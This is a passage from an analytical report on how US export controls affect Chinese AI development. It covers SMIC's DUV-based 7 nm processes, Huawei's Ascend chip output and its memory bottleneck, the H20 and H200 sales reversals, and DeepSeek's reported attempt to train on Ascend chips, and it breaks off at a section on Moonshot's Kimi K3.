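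Mistral suits the second comparison because it publishes models and can buy Nvidia's best chips. In a December 2025 ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, 23 of the 25 highest-scoring open models were Chinese and one was Mistral's. But more than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong models, so the count mostly reflects how many there are. A better measure would be the share of its best models that each company publishes, accounting for its budget and whether it sells cloud services.

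Sudden changes in chip supply would be more informative still, because their timing has little to do with new models or changes in fashion. The ban on Nvidia's H20 from April to July 2025, for example, was too short to redirect a research programme, but a company that relied on H20s for inference could quickly decide to let others run its models. If such companies published more when the chips were blocked and less when they became available, compared with companies that didn't use H20s, that would be much stronger evidence than the timing of forks.

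## Huawei's AI chips and the controls on chipmaking machines

A Chinese company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips can turn to domestic ones, and Huawei's Ascend series leads that market. The controls bring Huawei customers but restrict access to the machines and memory needed to make its chips, so the net effect of the controls depends on what Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, can produce.

### How a factory prints a chip

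A chip factory builds up a processor in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The factory dissolves part of the coating, etches away the material it no longer covers, and moves on to the next layer. How fine the pattern can be depends on the light:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

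Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the process, and SemiAnalysis gives 0.25 as its lower physical limit. SMIC's machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, according to TechPowerUp. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so their smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A line needs a gap beside it, so the smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) is about 72 nm in theory and nearly 80 nm in practice. An ordinary EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, has a theoretical minimum pitch of about 20 nm.

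In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that the closest metal lines in SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nm apart. A DUV machine can't print lines that close together in a single exposure. A factory can expose the layer twice, with the second set of lines falling in the gaps of the first, but a small misalignment can ruin the chip. For its finest layers, SMIC appears to use a method that aligns itself. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for every printed one. Repeating these steps gives four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, by printing lines 128 nm apart and dividing that spacing by four to get 32 nm. The factory then needs further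 exposures to cut the lines to length.

Factories generally can't use DUV economically beyond quadruple patterning. Every extra round takes time and gives the factory another chance to introduce a defect, which is why the head of the German optics company Zeiss expects Chinese factories to struggle commercially without EUV (Digital Citizen, *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*). However, exposing a layer twice with DUV costs much less than exposing it once with EUV and uses half the energy, according to calculations in an article on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. If so, much of SMIC's disadvantage must come from the layers that need more than two rounds and from the chips it has to throw away.

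Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer, it is roughly

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.3 per square centimetre, a number chosen only for illustration. A phone chip of 140 square millimetres then has a yield of 66 per cent, but a piece of silicon of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in its main AI chip of 2025, has a yield of only 14 per cent. With a third as many defects the yields would be 87 and 51 per cent. A factory with a difficult process can therefore make good phone chips and still lose most of its AI chips.

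### What SMIC has made

SMIC was already shipping chips made on its first 7 nm process, N+1, in the summer of 2022, before the October rule. It did this without EUV, as TSMC had when it reached 7 nm in 2018. In 2023 SMIC made the processor for Huawei's comeback phone on a second version, N+2. In late 2025 Huawei began selling phones with the Kirin 9030, made on N+3. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed these processes with machines it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones.

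N+3 packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, and about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Density is only one measure of a process, however. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, although Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that difference to Huawei's core design.

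In 2020 Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, which is denser than N+3. It lost access later that year under BIS's rule on foreign-made chips, and five years later SMIC still could not match that density. The 2020 rule, not the AI chip controls of 2022, therefore clearly delayed Huawei's phone chips by more than five years.

The slowdown at SMIC is harder to measure. In an older article, SemiAnalysis put SMIC about five years behind in advanced logic and concluded that Western controls had slowed China's progress. But SMIC was already about four years behind when it first shipped 7 nm chips, so most of that gap predates the 2022 rule. SMIC's lack of EUV machines matters more from here on. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with its next generation, but only by using quadruple patterning on more layers. The experts in *China can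 make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that going much further would make economic sense.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC's 7 nm processes produce substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC's, and JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished product, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC. A long cycle ties up money and makes engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change has worked.

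TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted in March that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for large AI chips, but the research institute Epoch AI believes that Huawei is using N+3 for its current AI chip, the Ascend 950. Huawei appears to have dealt with the low yields by using smaller pieces of silicon (dies). The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the previous model had two of about 665. In the illustration above, that change alone would raise the yield from 14 to 30 per cent, but it would also leave each chip with less silicon to calculate with.

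### Machines from Europe and Japan

To make more of these chips, SMIC needs more machines, and countries other than the United States also sell them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how US controls changed that trade. It uses monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 by the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, in 32 customs categories covering chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. The US measures took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, and only the last two covered machines.

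The study makes three comparisons at once: before and after a measure, China and other destinations, and controlled and uncontrolled products. Roughly, it calculates

effect = (growth of controlled exports to China ÷ growth of controlled exports elsewhere) ÷ (growth of uncontrolled exports to China ÷ growth of uncontrolled exports elsewhere)

The first ratio removes the effect of a worldwide boom in chipmaking machines. Dividing it by the second removes the effect of anything that changed all of China's semiconductor trade by the same proportion.

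| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | −21.6% |
| US machines | No significant change |
| Machines from the six other exporters, average | +66.2% |
| EU machines | +139% |
| Singaporean machines | +94% |
| Japanese machines | +65% |
| Taiwanese machines | −37.7% |
| Taiwanese chips | −25.8% |

The fall in US chip exports is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 39 per cent to no change. The evidence for a rise in other countries' machine exports is much stronger, with an interval from about 38 to 100 per cent. That rise is equivalent to about $11.45 billion a year. It took about eight months to become large, which is plausible because buyers order these machines long in advance.

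The US controls may not have caused all of the rise. Chinese industrial policy may have increased demand for the same machines that Washington controlled, and the three comparisons can't separate this demand from the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for separate Chinese demand in each broader product group, the estimate fell to about 37 per cent. Chinese factories were also buying early because they expected Dutch and Japanese controls. Bonnet and colleagues give fear of those controls as one reason why the effect of the November 2023 measures, 74.2 per cent, was far larger than the 28 per cent for October 2022. Some of the purchases may therefore have replaced later ones, but the data end too soon to show whether purchases then fell.

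This buying weakened the controls because the machines still on sale included DUV models, the kind SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips. A factory that owns one can keep using it for years, whatever governments decide later. China's total imports of chipmaking equipment rose while the controls were in force, so the US measures changed where the machines came from without reducing the total supply. Figures for trade in new machines don't cover spare parts and service.

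But the customs categories don't separate machines for advanced chips from machines for the simple chips in cars and washing machines, and many of the machines probably went to factories that make simple chips. US machine exports didn't fall measurably either, which suggests that much of this trade was never restricted. SMIC couldn't get an EUV machine from another supplier, because ASML is the only maker. The purchases mainly helped China print more chips, and did much less to help it print finer ones.

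China is also trying to build its own machines. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes a state-funded project, coordinated with Huawei, whose DUV machines had moved beyond prototypes by July 2026. EUV machines will take longer. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV while research on EUV continues. ASML's chief executive has put China ten to fifteen years behind (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*). ASML has a commercial interest in that question, but Epoch AI also expects no useful Chinese EUV machine before 2030.

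### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder. These shipments are weak evidence of what China can manufacture, because Huawei had a stockpile of more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which it had obtained by getting around the controls. CSIS gives a lower figure of 2 million dies and reports that shell companies placed the orders. The main model, the 910C, contains two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million chips, more than Huawei's estimated shipments for both years together.

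Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei AI chips for 2026, the same number that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory available for each chip model.

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
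| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

So about two thirds of the chips with true HBM depend on foreign memory. The mix is uncertain. Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, had spoken of 600,000 910Cs, for example. But memory explains the pattern well. Output can't exceed the scarcer of the two main components:

chips = min(good dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM ÷ HBM per chip)

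The supply of processor dies is no longer the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. These are forecasts, and Huawei has to share SMIC's wafers with other chip designers and its own phone business. Even so, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a much tighter limit. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. TrendForce reports that grey-market sellers typically charge several times the normal price, and Chinese chipmakers have raised their own prices.

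The main domestic supplier of HBM is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Progress in 2026 may have been slower. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If that is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

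Huawei says both versions of the Ascend 950 use HBM it developed itself, but when it announced them it didn't disclose how it makes the memory or which factory makes the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR has true HBM, because the memory sits too far from the processor in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, and because the memory's speed of 1.6 terabytes per second is half that of the older 910C.

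### The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's chips

Huawei scheduled the 950DT, the better of the two versions, for the last quarter of 2026. It does 8-bit calculations about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and its memory is about as fast as the H100's. Nvidia's B300 is much faster than both chips.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
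| Memory speed | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | 100 billion | 340 billion |
| Memory speed per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second |

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which the company began to introduce in the second half of 2026, widens the gap. Its memory runs at 22 terabytes per second, and Epoch AI expects an Nvidia chip to calculate about 17.5 times as fast as a Huawei chip in 2027. Epoch AI also multiplies performance per chip by the number of chips to estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

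The last row of the table shows where Ascend chips are competitive, if the assumed price is about right. In inference, a model first processes the whole question at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill needs a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory. Decode keeps fetching the model's parameters and the KV cache, so memory speed limits it. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slow memory, for prefill and is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT. This is a clear case of a US restriction changing the direction of a Chinese design, because engineers with plenty of HBM would not have had the same reason to split the product this way.

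Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a new system is meant to link 8,192. But distant chips in the larger system have to share connections, so its real speed depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show how well this works.

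In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Huawei says this will give it the equivalent of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers together. By the same count, a chip that the US company AMD planned for 2026 would have 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million in Huawei's target for 2031. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030.

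Huawei may move faster than its published plans. In 2025 it scheduled its next model, the Ascend 960, for the end of 2027 (TrendForce, *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026*, 2025). In September 2026 it moved one version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. We can't infer from a launch date how many chips Huawei can make.

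### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese officials had reportedly encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after the success of R1 in January. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025)). Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). One source called these problems the main reason the launch slipped from May, according to the version of the report reproduced by OODA Loop.

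Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on a single report, so the repetition doesn't make it more certain. The story is technically plausible. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists unstable chips, slower links between them and weaker software as the known problems with Ascend, and all three hurt training more than inference. During training, all the chips have to stay in step, so one failure can stop them all. For inference, a company can split the work among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on.

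DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, about 15 months after R1 and 11 months after the reported date for R2. The failed runs on Huawei's chips must have delayed DeepSeek, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The 11-month gap doesn't measure that delay, because V4 may be a different and more ambitious model than the R2 planned for May 2025, and DeepSeek had reportedly gone back to Nvidia by August.

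It is also unclear which chips trained V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. That would be a big change from 2025, but the statement leaves open whether DeepSeek used them for the main training run or only for a smaller part, such as post-training. The evidence on inference is better. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's documentation describes and demonstrates V4 running on Ascend from the day of the model's release. To be ready that early, Huawei probably had access to the model beforehand.

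Accounts of the wider market also differ. A report reproduced on SemiWiki found that customers mostly used Huawei's processors for inference, whereas Tom's Hardware calls Ascend the backbone of many training clusters in China. Both could be right, since those clusters may train small or specialised models. Huawei itself trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021, so training on them is possible, but the R2 report casts doubt on whether an outside company could train a frontier model on them in 2025 without losing months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

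The R2 episode is one of the few cases in which a change of direction seems to have slowed a particular model. If the report is accurate, the immediate pressure for the change came from Chinese officials. Beijing had wanted domestic chips long before 2022, but officials would have found it harder to argue for a worse chip if DeepSeek could have counted on buying the best American ones.

### A protected market and a missing machine

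CSIS argues that the controls only briefly set back China's chip industry and prompted an all-out effort to do without foreign technology. The evidence for a protected market is strong. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero", though this is partly because Beijing has discouraged purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Both developments are what one would expect from Dohmen's argument about customers.

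The extra customers probably help Huawei most with its software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, had few demanding users. Epoch AI describes how the controls could change that by pushing more work onto Ascend, which exposes problems for Huawei to fix and gives its engineers an early look at what new models need. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 would have helped Huawei in this way. Huawei doesn't need foreign chipmaking machines to improve its software, so the controls bring it more users without hindering this work much.

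The controls have had mixed effects on die production. SMIC has plenty of orders, and its capacity is growing, partly thanks to DUV machines bought abroad. It is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, at the government's direction according to Ahmad and Wagner, so the knowledge is spreading beyond one company. The controls may well have increased China's output of 7 nm chips, since Huawei would otherwise have kept ordering from TSMC. But each chip is worse and probably more expensive than the one Huawei would have bought. More orders don't give SMIC the shorter-wavelength light of an EUV machine, and until it has one, the protected market mainly lets it sell more chips of an older generation.

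Memory is the stage at which the restrictions clearly outweigh the extra demand, at least for now. Customers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make, and HBM is the main reason. Epoch AI's figures show how this may change. Leaving out foreign memory, it divides Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute into two factors:

2026: 73 times the usable HBM × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte of HBM ≈ 200
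2028: 11 times the usable HBM × 9 times the compute per gigabyte of HBM ≈ 100

As Chinese memory production grows, the first factor shrinks quickly. The second grows because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, and the lack of EUV machines is a large part of the reason. The main bottleneck therefore shifts from memory, which CXMT is learning to make, to EUV machines, which nobody in China can yet build.

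The two claims therefore describe different stages. The controls have probably sped up China's development of a usable software system for its own AI chips, and perhaps its progress toward making 7 nm chips in large numbers. But they have also made Chinese companies wait longer for a chip as good as Nvidia's, and reduced the total compute that Huawei can supply. CSIS could still prove right in the long run, if Chinese toolmakers that would never have found customers in an open market eventually match ASML.

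In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Even then, Huawei's output would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Until domestic supply grows well beyond that, a Chinese developer's compute will depend heavily on how many American chips it can buy, rent or smuggle.

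## The H20 and H200: sales banned, allowed and discouraged

Chinese companies' legal access to American AI chips changed several times between April 2025 and November 2026. The US government blocked Nvidia's H20, allowed it again and then licensed the much stronger H200, while the Chinese government held back many of the chips that Washington had cleared. These reversals are about as close to an experiment as anything in the history of the controls. If US rules alone kept Chinese companies short of compute, their purchases should have recovered when Washington relaxed the rules.

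### What the two chips can do

To keep the H20 under the October 2023 limits, Nvidia reduced its computing speed but kept its memory and its links to other chips fast. Its total processing performance (TPP) is just under 2,400, one of the thresholds for the lower tier. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Nvidia did not weaken it for China.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
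| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 6.7 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes | 1.5 |
| Memory speed | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second | 1.2 |
| Link to other chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second | 1.0 |

How much better the H200 is depends on the task. A chip has to fetch data from memory and calculate with it, and it can do both at once, so roughly

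time = max(operations ÷ calculating speed, bytes fetched ÷ memory speed)

Calculation and memory transfer take equal time at 74 operations per byte on the H20 and at 412 on the H200. Writing an answer token by token takes few operations per byte. At 50, for example, memory speed limits both chips, and the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20. The large multiplications in training can need more than 1,000 operations per byte, and at that level the H200 is 6.7 times as fast.

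DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. On the same number of H20s it would have taken about a year, assuming the chips were busy for the same share of the time. A company can still train on H20s, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-Large, but it needs several times as many chips to finish as quickly.

### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed, the features that made it useful. Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. The popularity of DeepSeek's models probably drove some of those orders, and others may have been stockpiling. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that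 ended in April, before shipments stopped, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply commitments it could no longer use.

Three months later the government reversed the ban, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then some of its Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025).

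On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied. In August Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. The large orders Nvidia had expected never came, which it blamed on geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

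H20 sales were about 1 per cent of their level before the ban, even though Washington was issuing licences again. Beijing's guidance was probably the main reason, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because buyers had stocked up before April, and losing their supply for three months gave them reason to look elsewhere even without official advice.

Tencent's statements show how stockpiles delayed the effects of the restrictions. In May 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told investors the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November Tencent said its capital spending for the year would be lower than it had forecast, and executives attributed this to the supply of AI chips. By then the US and Chinese governments were both limiting that supply.

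The H20 ban may also have been connected to the delay of DeepSeek's R2. In June 2025, employees of Chinese cloud companies reportedly expected a shortage of Nvidia chips to slow R2's adoption, because most of their customers ran R1 on H20s. A shortage would have limited how many people could use R2, but it would not explain why DeepSeek had trouble training it.

### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, after trade talks with China, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the BIS rule of January 2026, the seller had to show that US buyers had an adequate supply, and China could receive no more than half as many chips as US customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for China were to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after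 Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

American officials then seem to have tried to speed up the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

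Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favor Chinese chips for inference. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run so many chips.

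By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If that figure is right, Beijing was holding back chips with the combined 8-bit speed of about 1.2 million Huawei Ascend 950s, slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

But the estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Few chips had arrived before July, so earlier sales can't explain the gap. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most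 of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate is too high. A total of about 80,000 would fit better with reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why or saying whether it might resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave up little revenue. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter, and its August forecast had assumed no sales of data-centre AI chips to China.

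### How much time the shortage cost

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get. At the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still banned, cost more than 20 million yuan. These were asking prices from one unnamed person, but a university's procurement results in October also recorded the purchase of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

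ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that Nvidia could sell to China under the US rules. At list price, the cards came to more than $35 billion, about two thirds of what Alibaba alone plans to invest in AI over three years. Companies don't spend that much on weaker hardware if they have all the compute they need. The cards are probably more useful for running models than for training large ones, so the order suggests a shortage of capacity to serve customers at least as much as a delay to new models.

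We can get a rough idea of how long a missing shipment might delay a developer. Suppose a company has compute equivalent to 100,000 H200s and would have had 190,000 if it could have imported another 90,000. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, the company would need

log(190,000 / 100,000) / log(4) ≈ 0.46 years

to make up the difference, or between five and six months. If it already had the equivalent of 500,000, the same missing shipment would cost it about six weeks. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they have, including the chips they rent abroad, so these figures only illustrate how much the answer depends on a company's other supplies.

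For the H200, however, US rules were no longer the main limit in the summer of 2026. ByteDance's US licence allowed it to buy 100,000, but Beijing let it bring only about 10,000 into the mainland. A larger licence would have made no immediate difference there, and any delay from the missing 90,000 was due to Beijing's decision. US rules still kept out Blackwell chips, and earlier US rules had left Chinese companies with fewer chips to begin with. But the high H200 prices of late 2026 can't be used to measure what US controls cost Chinese developers that year.

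### Why Beijing held chips back

Beijing's policy suggests that China still needed American chips and was rationing them. It let in H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and a government that could do without Nvidia would have little reason to let in any. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues instead that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the market. Domestic chips had certainly gained ground, as Beijing had wanted since its 2015 chip roadmap, but James's account fits poorly with Beijing's policy and with the tripled price of H200 servers.

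Another explanation is that US policy had hardened Beijing's position, and the timing supports it. Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency was already a decade old by April 2025, but until then it had not stopped Chinese companies from buying billions of dollars' worth of H20s. Strong official objections came only after Washington had cut off the supply and then restored it. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting.

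Other things changed over the same months, though. Huawei had better chips to sell, and plenty of them because it had stockpiled dies from TSMC. Beijing was also negotiating with Washington over trade and may have wanted to show that it didn't need a concession on chips. So the timing doesn't prove that the ban caused the refusal, but it counts against the idea that China's existing plans would have led to the same import limits without it. Those plans had coexisted for years with almost unrestricted purchases from Nvidia.

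If US policy provoked Beijing into limiting imports of the chips, the time Chinese developers lost to those limits is part of the policy's effect on pace. In that case, without the controls, ByteDance would have faced neither the US ban nor China's response to it. If Beijing would have limited imports anyway, the delay was a result of China's own strategy.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

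Huang has long argued that the United States should sell chips to China because sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In his view, bans force Chinese chipmakers to innovate while protecting them from competition (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). In his December 2026 testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

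The argument depends mainly on software. Moving programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN takes time and money, so a developer will usually stay with Nvidia if it can. Huawei then doesn't get the customers that Dohmen argues controls would send it. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

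Critics reply that the chips would help China build better AI immediately. Amodei says that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The criticism comes from both parties in Congress. At Huang's hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

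The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of each side's case. Beijing had to restrain companies that wanted Nvidia's chips, so Huang is probably right that unrestricted sales would take customers from Huawei. But Washington can't make China dependent just by offering to sell, because Beijing can refuse. Beijing has more reason to refuse when American officials say openly that dependence is the goal. Huang's condition that America always get the best chips first gives China another reason to keep developing its own.

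Beijing's division of the market further weakens the dependence argument. Beijing reserved inference for domestic chips where it could, which protected the business in which Huawei is most competitive. It admitted H200s for training, where they do most to improve Chinese frontier models. On those terms, H200 sales do much of the harm that critics fear while taking relatively few customers from Huawei.

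Another argument for selling to China is that American companies need the revenue for research. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) note in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's sales in 2022, and describe the controls as a tax on the companies that America relies on for its lead. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026 with almost no help from China, so the controls have not visibly held it back yet. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost sales may matter little while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but argue that companies plan long-term research around the size of their future market.

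They want stricter controls, together with tax credits for the companies that lose sales, because they think the reversals combine the disadvantages of banning sales and allowing them. China can stockpile when the rules are loose, and American companies never get a market they can plan around. The A800, the H800 and the H20s that Chinese companies bought before April 2025 fit that description well. The H200 fits less well, because when Washington loosened the rules in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out of the mainland.

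## Kimi K3 and the use of restricted chips

In July 2026, when very few H200s had reached mainland China, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Yu (2026) writes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that K3 drew attention because Moonshot had comparatively limited computing resources. If a Chinese company had built such a model without Nvidia's best chips, the controls seemed to have failed. Within a week, however, a White House official alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and copied from an American model. If he was right, K3 is mainly evidence of how much the controls let through.

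### How Moonshot built K3

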